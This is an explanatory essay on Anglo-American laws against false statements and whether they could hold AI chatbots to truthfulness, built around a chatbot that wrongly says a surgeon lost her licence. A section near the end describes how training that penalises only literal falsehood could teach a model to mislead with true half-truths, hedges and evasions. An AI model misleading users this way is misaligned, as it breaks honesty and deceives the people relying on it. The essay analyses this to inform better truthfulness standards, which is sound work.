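# Laws against false statements and whether they can require AI systems to be truthful

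## The laws that punish falsehood and what they have in common

Anglo-American law has no general offence of lying. It punishes falsehood only where an oath, a bargain, a sale, an election or somebody's reputation is at stake. Five bodies of law cover most of these cases: perjury, fraud, false advertising, the election-lie statutes of some American states, and defamation. Legislatures and judges developed all of them for human speakers and the companies that speak through them. Chatbots now make factual statements too, often about real people, and courts have to work out which of these laws, if any, apply when those statements are false.

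Section 179 of the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* is the closest thing to a general offence of lying. A person commits the offence by sending a message that conveys information they know to be false, if they intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and have no reasonable excuse. The offence took effect on 31 January 2024, and Antoniou, a scholar at the University of Essex, counts internet trolls among its targets. It doesn't cover most lies. Someone who lies only to look impressive, for example, intends no harm. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of free speech is an obstacle to any broader law, and four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected.

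### The shared elements

The five laws draw on the same set of elements. Someone makes a statement, and it is false. The falsehood is material, meaning it could influence the decision of the person or body receiving it. The speaker has a guilty state of mind, and somebody relies on the statement or is harmed by it.

Almost every item on that list has an exception. Fraud does not always require a false statement. Stuart Green's *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* explains that mail fraud, securities fraud and false pretences require deceptive speech or conduct, but not an assertion or literal falsity. False advertising law often does not require a guilty mind.

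These laws differ most in the harm they require. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld convictions for wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) in a case where a painting company won work on two Philadelphia landmarks by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business supplied no paint. It passed invoices along for a fee, while the company bought from its usual suppliers. Pennsylvania got paintwork that met its expectations, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Prosecutors had to prove a scheme to obtain money or property by material falsehoods, but not that the company meant to cause the state an economic loss.

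The Court found support for this in an 1840 case, in which a Maine court upheld the conviction of a man who traded away a horse as "the Charley" when he knew it was a different horse, although he insisted that the substitute was worth at least what the buyer gave for it. A victim who sues for damages in the tort of deceit, however, must show economic loss, while perjury requires no loss of any kind.

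These laws punish only material falsehoods, which excludes trivial ones. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that courts use the same test for perjury and for lies to federal agencies. A falsehood is material if it is of a kind that tends to influence, or could influence, the body that receives it. It is therefore no defense that the official already knew the truth and ignored the lie.

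The test for materiality in fraud is less settled. At common law, a falsehood is material if it would matter to a reasonable person making the same choice, or if the speaker knew or should have known that it would matter to this particular listener. In *Kousisis*, the government argued for a narrower test, under which the falsehood must go to the essence of the bargain. The Court did not choose between the tests because the defendants had not disputed that their lies were material. Defamation has no element called materiality, but the statement must be of a kind that damages a reputation, which excludes trivial falsehoods in much the same way.

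### Who must prove what

American courts use three standards of proof. Preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. It is the default in civil cases, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), because it lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". The Court applies it even to civil claims of securities fraud. Clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, means the claim is highly probable. The Constitution requires it in certain free-speech cases, including libel suits by public officials. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard.

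No court attaches exact percentages to these phrases. As a rough illustration, though, jurors who are 70 percent sure that a speaker knew a statement was false should find against the speaker under the first standard and acquit under the third.

The U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter contains two federal perjury offences. Section 1621 covers anyone who, under oath or penalty of perjury, willfully states a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". Section 1623 covers anyone who "knowingly" makes a false material declaration in court or grand jury proceedings. A related offence, in section 1001 of the U.S. Code's criminal title, requires no oath. It covers material falsehoods in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, except in what parties and their lawyers submit to the judge in a court case.

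| Law | Who may bring a case | State of mind | Standard of proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury and false statements to government (18 U.S.C. 1621, 1623, 1001) | Federal prosecutors | 1621: willfulness and disbelief in the statement. 1623: knowledge of falsity. 1001: knowledge and willfulness | Beyond reasonable doubt | A fine, up to five years in prison, or both; longer maximums for some terrorism, sex-offence and intelligence-court matters |
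| Fraud | Prosecutors for the crime; the deceived party for deceit | Crime: intent to defraud. Deceit: knowledge of falsity or, in many courts, recklessness about it (scienter) | Crime: beyond reasonable doubt. Civil: preponderance for securities fraud; clear and convincing for deceit in many states | Wire fraud: generally up to 20 years in prison. Civil: damages, or cancellation of the contract |
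| False advertising | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, competitors, and consumers under many state laws | Often none | Usually preponderance | Orders to stop, damages or refunds, and civil penalties in some cases |
| Election-lie statutes (some states) | Prosecutors or election commissions; candidates in some states | Usually knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard of it | Beyond reasonable doubt for crimes; varies in civil and administrative cases | Fines, and jail under some statutes |
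| Defamation | The person whose reputation suffers | Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice: knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard of it. Private people usually need to prove only negligence | Clear and convincing for actual malice; generally preponderance for the rest | Damages |

The state of mind and the standard of proof listed in the table's columns together decide many cases. To prove wire fraud, for instance, prosecutors must show an intent to defraud, not just a false claim and a payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Corruption and the Limits of Federal Fraud Statutes* quotes one court that described this as a specific intent to deceive in order to cause a loss or make a gain.

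The laws in the election row are the least legally secure. *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says courts are sharply split on whether government may punish campaign lies in general. A court may therefore refuse to uphold such a statute when a prosecutor tries to use it.

### How a chatbot comes to state a falsehood

A patient asks a chatbot about the surgeon who will operate on her. The chatbot gives the surgeon's name and answers that she lost her licence in 2019. In fact, the surgeon has held her licence continuously since she qualified. Nobody at the company behind the chatbot wrote the sentence, and probably nobody there has heard of the surgeon.

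The software that produced it is a large language model, which works by predicting text. The company that develops the model trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the fragment that actually comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, based on the question and what it has written so far. The program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In a second stage of training, people rate answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Many chatbots can also search the web, and the pages they find become part of the text that the model continues.

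None of these steps checks the finished sentence against the register of doctors, unless somebody has connected the model to it. This may do little harm on a famous subject, because the training text repeats the right answer many times. An obscure surgeon may appear there twice or never, while news stories about other surgeons who lost their licences are plentiful, and their phrasing fits her name as well as theirs. Once the model has written "lost her licence in", a year has to follow, and 2019 reads as smoothly as a true date would. Sometimes the training text itself contains the error. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, noted that GPT-3, an early model, repeated the superstition that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The tone of an answer doesn't reveal these errors either. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have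 a legal duty to tell the truth?*, observed that answers rarely carried any signal of confidence, and cited evidence that human raters find assertive answers more believable. They call such models "incidental truth tellers", and expect better data and expert feedback to reduce the errors but not eliminate them. A fluent, confident output that is false or made up is usually called a hallucination.

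### Truthfulness and honesty

It is tempting to say that the chatbot lied about the surgeon, but the word runs two questions together. Evans and colleagues separate them. An AI system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true. It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing. To check truthfulness one looks at the world, and to check honesty one looks at the speaker's beliefs. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all true, and this makes the connection plain:

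states S → believes S → S is true

Honesty secures the first arrow and freedom from delusion the second. A speaker with both is truthful, and a falsehood can enter when either arrow fails. (Perfection is out of reach, so in practice Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.)

People often say false things that they sincerely believe. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely announces something that other staff know to be false. A hospital receptionist who believes the chatbot's wrong answer and repeats it to a caller does the same. Courts face this problem all the time, and Griffin (2018) argues in *Honesty Without Truth* that they handle it badly. In Griffin's account, investigations and trials reward compliant statements and confident opinions, and a fixation on catching liars can make the results less accurate.

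A rarer and stranger case is a statement that is dishonest but true. Suppose a witness to a car crash believes that the light was green but swears that it was red to help a friend, and the light was in fact red. On a literal reading, the witness has violated section 1621 by swearing to something "which he does not believe to be true". But the Supreme Court's usual summary of the offence, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, refers to false testimony, and section 1623 expressly requires a false declaration, so the witness should escape conviction.

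For an AI system, falsehood is easier to prove than dishonesty. Anyone with access to the medical register can show that the sentence about the surgeon is untrue. To show that it was dishonest, they would have to establish that the model has beliefs and then find out what they were. This is one reason Evans and colleagues would start by holding AI systems to truthfulness.

### One sentence, five audiences

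When only the patient has read the sentence, the surgeon's interest at stake is her reputation. If the patient cancels the operation and goes elsewhere, the surgeon's natural claim is defamation. The obvious defendants are the developer and the deployer (the company that offers the model to users, often the same firm), but it is far from clear that either of them "said" anything.

A former patient who is suing the surgeon over a failed operation might copy the sentence into an affidavit and sign it under penalty of perjury. Section 1001 would not apply, because a party is submitting the document to a judge. Perjury still could, depending on what the patient believed. Trusting the chatbot would be an honest mistake and not a crime, but a patient who had already checked the register and found the licence intact could be in serious legal trouble. The false statement must also be material, which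 depends on the lawsuit. A lost licence could plainly influence the court in a malpractice case, but the same statement might well be immaterial in a dispute with a neighbour over a fence.

A rival clinic then puts the sentence in an advertisement. The surgeon can object as a competitor, and a regulator can object on behalf of consumers. The clinic's sincere belief in what its chatbot said is generally not a defense.

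In the investor's case, the rival clinic's owner emails the claim, knowing it is false, to an investor choosing between the two practices, who then invests in the rival. Under *Kousisis*, it is no defence that the rival clinic was a sound investment. The owner could still contest materiality. The common-law test looks easy to meet, because a reasonable investor would care whether one of the two surgeons had lost her licence. Under the government's narrower test, however, the owner could reply that the bargain was for a share in the owner's own clinic, and that everything said about that clinic was accurate.

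Finally, the surgeon runs for the state legislature, and an opponent's campaign posts the sentence. In a state with an election-lie statute, she may be able to file a complaint, if the statute survives a constitutional challenge. Her defamation claim is now harder to win, because a candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the sentence was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When she was a private citizen, proof of carelessness would have been enough in most states.

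## What counts as a false statement

The sentence about the surgeon's licence is an easy case. The medical register contradicts it, so it is false under all five laws. Cases are harder when every word is accurate but the listener is left believing something untrue, or when the speaker prefaces the claim with "I think". The laws treat these cases differently, and an argument that fails in a fraud trial can be a complete defence to perjury.

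### True but evasive answers

Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe. In 1962, the company held 37 bank accounts in five countries. It later sought protection from its creditors, and in June 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said no. "Have you ever?" the lawyer asked. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer then asked about other people who might be holding accounts for him.

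Bronston's answers were true. He had no Swiss account on the day of the hearing, and his company had once had one in Zurich. But he had previously held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that deliberately giving half of the truth in place of a proper answer can be a lie by implication. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

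Chief Justice Burger's opinion started from the wording of section 1621, which covers a witness who states something he does not believe. Bronston had only implied something he did not believe. Burger accepted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably draw the implication. But he said that in a courtroom the lawyer is responsible for noticing when an answer doesn't fit the question, and that one more question would have exposed the Geneva account. Burger also worried that some honest witnesses would be afraid to testify if juries could convict them on a guess about what they meant to imply, since people under pressure misunderstand questions or read too much into them.

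Lawyers call this the literal-truth defence, because the words were accurate even if they misled. It does not protect every answer that is true in some sense. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a witness who says that he entered a store five times on a day when he entered it 50 times. Someone who went in 50 times did, in a sense, go in five times, but Burger doubted that the answer was even technically true, because an answer must be judged against the question it purports to answer, and "five" is the wrong answer to "how many times?" Bronston's conviction was reversed because his answer visibly did not address the question. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for prosecutors, explains that the jury considers whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he meant to divert the questioning.

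The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) dealt with a similar problem outside the courtroom. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, and later another $20,000 and $89,000. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting its loans. Thompson received an invoice for $269,120.58, the $219,000 he had borrowed plus interest. He phoned to dispute it, saying that he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from" and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under 18 U.S.C. 1014, which makes it a crime to knowingly make "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan, and a jury convicted him.

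Thompson argued that he had in fact borrowed $110,000, even though he later borrowed more. The lower courts thought this made no difference, because they read the statute to cover misleading statements too. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that "false" means "not true", and that in many other statutes Congress wrote "false or misleading" when it wanted to cover misleading statements as well. The government had conceded at oral argument that a true statement can mislead. One example discussed there was a doctor who truthfully claims to have performed an operation a hundred times, but doesn't mention that only one of the patients survived.

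The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found Thompson's statements false. The Court agreed with both sides that "at least some context" is relevant to that question, but did not say how much. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

Justice Alito, in a separate opinion, imagined a girl who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate. Her mother asks whether she ate them all, and she answers, "I ate three." Her words are true taken alone, but Alito wrote that in context she is saying she ate only three, which is false. He saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and statements that merely mislead. Justice Jackson thought there was little left to decide, since the trial judge had properly told the jury to look for false statements and it had found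 them. If lower courts follow Alito, *Thompson* may change few outcomes, because Thompson's own statement seems much like the girl's. He disputed a bill for $269,000 by saying that he had borrowed $110,000.

Prosecutors can also sometimes choose a broader statute. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Sabaini, a federal agent, under section 1001. Sabaini had not told his agency that a man it was considering as an informant had taken part in an unauthorised drug deal. He could not rely on *Thompson*, because section 1001 expressly covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device" as well as making false statements.

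### Half-truths and silence

Fraud law is much stricter than perjury law about statements that are true but misleading, and Burger explained why in a footnote to *Bronston*. A person who commits fraud generally chooses which facts to present and how to arrange them, whereas in court the lawyers and the judge largely control which facts come out. Someone who chooses the facts can create a false impression using only true statements, so fraud law holds that person responsible for the impression.

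A half-truth is a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but misleading because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, sued for securities fraud, arguing that a regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends like this one.

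Moab relied on Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact and also prohibits omitting a material fact needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. The Court unanimously held that this second prohibition covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor's illustration, which SCOTUSblog quotes, is a child who has eaten a whole cake. He makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. Moab could therefore sue over a statement that an omission made misleading, but not over the omission alone.

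People and companies can sometimes be liable for what they leave out. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, and section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if it omits a required fact. In the ordinary law of deceit, a trustee may have a duty to disclose facts, and a seller who paints over a crack to hide it can be liable without saying anything. It is also unclear when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, a question the U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to answer in *Macquarie*. This is the most important question for chatbots, because they nearly always say something.

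### The gist of a statement

Libel courts judge a publication by its overall meaning, which sometimes helps the defendant. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a magazine profile by the journalist Janet Malcolm. He denied saying some of the words it quoted, including a description of himself as an "intellectual gigolo", which was not on Malcolm's tapes. The Supreme Court said that minor inaccuracies do not make a statement false if its gist, or "sting", is true. The test is whether the published version would affect a reader's mind differently from the truth.

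The Court applied the same idea to quotations. Even a deliberate change to a speaker's words does not count as a falsehood in libel law unless it materially changes their meaning. Malcolm had quoted Masson as saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", when on the tape he said he just liked it. The Court thought this difference immaterial, but it allowed the claim over the gigolo remark to go forward.

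Suppose the surgeon really had lost her licence, but in 2020, and a chatbot gave the year as 2019. The date is wrong, but she would almost certainly lose a libel suit over it because the damaging part is true.

Under the same way of reading, a defendant can also lose even if every sentence is accurate. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), the Tennessee Supreme Court considered a newspaper report about a woman who went to the Nichols home, found her husband there with Mrs Nichols, and shot Mrs Nichols in the arm. The report did not mention that Mr Nichols and some neighbours were there too, and that they had all been sitting in the living room talking. Readers would naturally conclude that Mrs Nichols was having an affair. The court held that the literal truth of the individual statements was no defence. Other courts are more cautious about implied meanings. Some require evidence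 that the publisher intended or endorsed the implication, which would be hard to show when a company's AI system wrote the sentence.

### Facts and opinions

Prefacing an accusation with "in my opinion" does little to protect the speaker from a libel suit. After a high-school wrestling match in Ohio ended in a brawl, a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone who had been there knew in their hearts that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about it. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a separate constitutional protection for opinion. Saying "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts that show it. The test is whether a reasonable reader could take the words to assert something provably false, and evidence could settle whether Milkovich had lied under oath. Insults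 and exaggerations that nobody would take literally remain protected, as do views that can't be proved or disproved, such as the view that a mayor who accepts the teachings of Marx and Lenin is showing abysmal ignorance.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) gave more weight to the words "we believe" in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, and pension funds that had bought the shares claimed that Omnicare's payments from drug manufacturers were illegal kickbacks. The funds argued that the statement was untrue but did not accuse Omnicare of lying, because section 11 does not require intent to deceive.

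The Court answered that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if it turns out to be wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market, when a competitor released a sharper one a month earlier. Her statement is false even if she doesn't know about the competitor's TV. If she says only that she believes her company's TVs have the highest resolution, her statement is true, because she does believe it.

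An opinion can still lead to liability in three ways:

- **The speaker doesn't hold it.** If the executive knows that her TVs rank second, "I believe they are the best" is a false statement about her own mind. If she thinks that she is lying and the TVs turn out to be the best after all, she is not liable, and in this she resembles the witness to the car crash who accidentally swore to the truth.
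- **It contains a false fact.** The executive might say that she believes her TVs are the sharpest because they use a patented technology. If the company has no such technology, it is liable for that part of the sentence, however sincere the rest of it is.
- **It misleads about its basis.** An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will expect that somebody looked into the question. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the opinion can mislead even though the company sincerely holds it.

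The Court limited the last of these. Investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence, so a company need not report that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. *Omnicare* is about securities filings and *Milkovich* about a newspaper column, but in both cases the Court considered what facts an audience will assume an opinion is based on.

### Four chatbot answers

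We can most easily see how these rules would apply to chatbots if we assume for now that a company is responsible for the output, and set aside what anyone at the company knew.

**An accurate but misleading summary.** A patient asks for a summary of a surgeon's career. The chatbot replies that the medical board investigated her in 2018, two patients sued her and she stopped operating at the city hospital in 2019. Each statement is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the board found nothing wrong, both patients dropped their suits and the hospital closed its surgical unit. Under *Thompson* this is probably not a false statement, although a judge who reads context as broadly as Alito does might disagree. The summary looks complete, so the patient has no reason to ask anything else, whereas Bronston's odd answer gave the lawyer a reason to ask again. In fraud law the summary is a clear half-truth,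 and in many states the surgeon could sue for defamation by implication. Consumer law would probably also treat it as deceptive if it appeared in an advertisement, because regulators judge an advertisement by its net impression.

A chatbot might hedge a guess by telling a patient, "She may have lost her licence." This is nearly impossible to fault under a literal-truth rule, because "may" commits the speaker to almost nothing. *Milkovich* is stricter because it also covers the facts a statement implies. The patient would probably assume that the chatbot had found something, perhaps a complaint or a news report. If it had only produced a likely-sounding sentence, the implied facts do not exist.

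*Omnicare* offers a more precise way to deal with such guesses. It is hard to say what a language model believes, so asking whether the speaker sincerely holds the opinion is little help. It is easier to ask what the opinion was based on, because that depends on what the system did before it answered, and the operator's logs may show whether it searched the medical register. The weakness is that this approach depends on what users expect. A patient who knows that chatbots guess may assume that nobody checked anything, and companies make a similar argument about their disclaimers. The chatbot could avoid the problem by saying that it has not been able to check her licence.

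**An invented citation.** The chatbot supports its claim by citing a 2019 ruling by the medical board, with a case number, but no such ruling exists. The citation is false even under the strictest literal reading, and hedging the claim doesn't change that. "I think she lost her licence, because the board ruled against her in 2019" still contains a false fact, just as the executive's remark about the patented technology does.

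The gist rule from libel law is too lenient here, because whether an error is minor depends on what the reader needs the answer for. Suppose the surgeon really did lose her licence, and the chatbot made up only the case number and a quotation from the ruling. She has no claim, because the damaging part is true, and under *Masson* even the made-up quotation doesn't give her one if the real ruling meant the same thing. But if a lawyer copies the citation into a court filing, the judge will not find the ruling, and it will be no excuse that a genuine one would have supported the same argument.

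**An answer in role-play.** A user asks for a scene from a thriller in which a corrupt official boasts of taking away the surgeon's licence. The boast is untrue, but it makes no claim about the real world. The Court in *Thompson* cited *Williams v. United States* (1982), a case about bad cheques, which held that a cheque is not a factual assertion and so cannot be true or false. Alito's opinion gives the example of a father who says that his idle son was "a big help" with raking the leaves. The statement is true in context because the mother knows the boy well and understands that he was no help. A person who requested a thriller is equally unlikely to be misled, and *Milkovich* protects words that no reasonable reader would take as fact.

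This protection depends on the audience knowing that it is reading fiction. If the user posts the scene online under the surgeon's real name without saying that it is fiction, other readers may take it as fact. A company can also set up the pretence, as when a health company instructs its chatbot to play a nurse called Anna. If a patient asks whether Anna is really a nurse and the chatbot says yes, it has given a false answer to a sincere question, and the patient never agreed to take part in a story.

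### A standard for AI

The big practical advantage of a literal-truth rule is that a tester can check each sentence of an answer against the records. This would catch the false claim about the surgeon's licence and the invented ruling. But Burger's reasons for the rule barely apply to chatbots. He relied on a trained questioner to expose evasions, and a patient asking about a surgeon has no lawyer to do that for her. He also wanted to protect witnesses who might otherwise be too frightened to testify, a concern that doesn't arise with a chatbot. A chatbot also selects and arranges the facts in its answer, and Burger treated fraud more strictly because the speaker has that control.

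The rule would also reward a model for misleading people in ways that the checker cannot detect. For example, a clinic might want a chatbot to promote a treatment. In training, the developer gives the model points when customers like an answer and deducts points for every literally false sentence. If a customer asks whether the treatment is proven, the model loses points for saying yes, because that is false. But it can truthfully say that thousands of patients have chosen the treatment and that a university hospital has published a study of it, without mentioning that the study found no benefit. Because the customer likes this answer and the checker finds no false sentence, training makes similar answers more likely.

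The model could also use simpler evasions, such as adding "may" to every claim, attributing claims to "some experts", or answering a slightly different question, as Bronston did. The scoring favours these answers whether or not anything in the model resembles a plan to deceive. A developer who penalises only literal falsehood should expect some of this behaviour, though how strongly real training would encourage it has to be tested. Evans and colleagues' definition of truthfulness, read strictly, has the same gap, since a system can mislead while stating only true things.

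The half-truth rule in *Macquarie* is a better starting point. A tester would work out what the answer asserts, given the question, and then check whether it omits a fact that would change what a reasonable user takes from it. The tester could forgive small errors, as libel courts do, but would have to judge them by the user's purpose. A wrong year in a biography is usually trivial, while a wrong digit in a drug dose could kill someone. The tester could also check the basis for hedged claims, as in *Omnicare*. A chatbot could still decline to answer or admit that it doesn't know, because the rule doesn't cover pure omissions.

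The main objection is that this standard is vague. Every summary leaves things out, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the surgeon's summary has to mention that the patients dropped their suits. A developer facing large penalties might make its model add so many qualifications that users stop reading them. *Omnicare* partly answers this objection, because a reasonable reader does not expect to hear every opposing fact. Some vagueness is tolerable in a test that developers run on their models, or in a civil rule whose usual penalty is money. It is much harder to defend in a criminal law, because someone could go to prison based on a jury's guess about what they meant to imply.

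## How falsity is proved

A medical register can settle whether a surgeon lost her licence. In many disputes, though, no such record exists or nobody can find it, so the result depends on which side has to prove its case and what evidence counts. The rules on both differ greatly between perjury, defamation and advertising law.

### One oath against another

Prosecutors who charge perjury under section 1621 must prove the testimony false with two independent witnesses, or with one witness and trustworthy evidence that supports that witness's account. In *Weiler v. United States* (1945), a man had sworn that he never bought certain car tyres and had only lent the money for them. A jury convicted him, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury about the two-witness rule. The Court noted that people who lose lawsuits often resent the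 witnesses against them and might retaliate with unfounded accusations of perjury. Honest witnesses can also remember the same event differently, so the Court thought it reasonable that a conviction should not rest on "an oath against an oath".

The supporting evidence can be a document. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, it must be independent and inconsistent with the defendant's innocence, but it need not confirm everything the witness said.

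The rule made it hard to punish witnesses who changed their stories. In *Hammer v. United States* (1926), a witness named Trinz had sworn in a bankruptcy case that he lent money to the bankrupt, and later swore that he had not. One of the two oaths had to be false, but the U.S. Supreme Court saw only one oath against the other, "with nothing to support either".

Congress made falsity easier to prove in 1970. Under section 1623(c) of the U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, prosecutors can rely on two sworn statements so inconsistent that one is "necessarily false", without showing which. Both statements must be material and recent enough to prosecute. The defendant has a defence if he believed each statement when he made it. Section 1623 also drops the two-witness rule.

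Courts read the word "necessarily" strictly. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Allen Caprice Stoudemire* (2011), for example, Stoudemire had pleaded guilty in April 2010 and sworn that he had grown marijuana at his house. In August, while trying to withdraw the plea, he swore that he had lied and had known nothing about the plants. The court upheld his convictions because the two accounts could not both be true.

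In *United States v. Porter* (1993), by contrast, the Eighth Circuit reversed a conviction because the defendant's two answers could both be literally true. Porter, who ran investment clubs, told a grand jury that he would "send out" a monthly newsletter, which he admitted falsifying. At a later hearing, a prosecutor asked whether he had mailed the newsletters, and he said no. His staff had typed and posted them on his instructions. One judge agreed to the reversal only reluctantly, pointing out that people ordinarily use "send" and "mail" interchangeably. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases Sample Indictment* avoids this problem by using an imaginary witness who is asked the same question twice, word for word, and answers "No" and then "Yes".

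### When the records are gone

Under the old common law of defamation, courts presumed that a damaging statement was false, and the publisher had to prove it true. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986) ended this presumption for many American cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer had published five articles suggesting that Maurice Hepps and his chain of stores had links to organised crime. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a private person who sues a media defendant over speech of public concern must prove that the statement is false. Public officials and public figures already had to do so.

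Justice O'Connor's opinion accepted that some plaintiffs will lose over false stories if they have the burden of proof, and that some publishers will have to pay for printing the truth if the burden is theirs. Nobody can count how many mistakes each rule would produce, because the burden only matters when the evidence leaves the truth uncertain. The Court chose to protect true speech, fearing that publishers would otherwise hold back accurate stories that they couldn't prove.

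In England, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. Section 2 of the *Defamation Act 2013* gives the defendant a defence if it shows that the statement's damaging meaning is substantially true. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains that the standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

Meeting this burden can take a lot of work. In *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd* (High Court, 2025), an actor sued over articles reporting that 20 women had accused him of groping, harassment and bullying. The newspaper called 26 witnesses in a six-week trial to prove that its reporting was true. The judge rejected one woman's allegation and found parts of some others unproved, but the newspaper won because the articles were substantially true overall. English claimants must also prove that each article they sue over caused or was likely to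 cause serious harm, which Clarke failed to do for seven of the eight.

Suppose that a fire has destroyed the medical board's records for 2019, and the surgeon sues over the statement that she lost her licence that year. She testifies that she kept it, a former colleague testifies that she lost it, and the court can't decide whom to believe. In an American case governed by *Hepps*, she loses because she hasn't proved the statement false. In England the publisher loses because it hasn't proved the statement true. (An American court would first have to decide whether *Hepps* covers an AI company at all, since the case was about a newspaper.)

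The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* describe a long-standing rule in English law that merely repeating what somebody else said is no defence. If a chatbot writes "according to a local news site, she lost her licence", a company responsible for the sentence must prove that she lost it, not just that the news site said so.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, often doesn't need to prove a claim false. In a 1972 decision about the drug company Pfizer, it ruled that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, quotes the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim breaks the law whether or not it is true. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the FTC reasoned that buyers shouldn't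 have to make an "economic gamble" on whether a product works.

A true claim about a product can be deceptive if the advertiser has no evidence for it. The FTC (1984) policy statement on substantiation explains that a factual claim about a product also implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it. Later proof that the product works does not undo the violation, though it may persuade the FTC not to bring a case.

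How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of checking, and what experts think is reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Law professor Tushnet (2015) notes that the evidence for a phrase like "medically proven" must satisfy the relevant scientific community.

In the D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. F.T.C* (2015), a juice company had advertised only the favourable part of its evidence. It had spent more than $35 million on pomegranate research. In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year and nine did not, and a measure of arterial plaque fell by up to 30 percent in the juice drinkers. Two larger randomised studies, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference, but the company kept advertising the 30 percent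 figure without mentioning them. Arnold & Porter's *POM Wonderful* (2015) reports that the court upheld most of the FTC's order against the company, but found that the FTC had not justified requiring at least two randomised trials before any future disease claim.

A competitor who sues under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, must prove more than the FTC must. The competitor has to show that the advertisement is false or misleading, and a lack of evidence behind the claim is generally not enough. If the advertisement is literally true but implies something false, courts usually want proof of how consumers understood it, and the standard proof is a survey.

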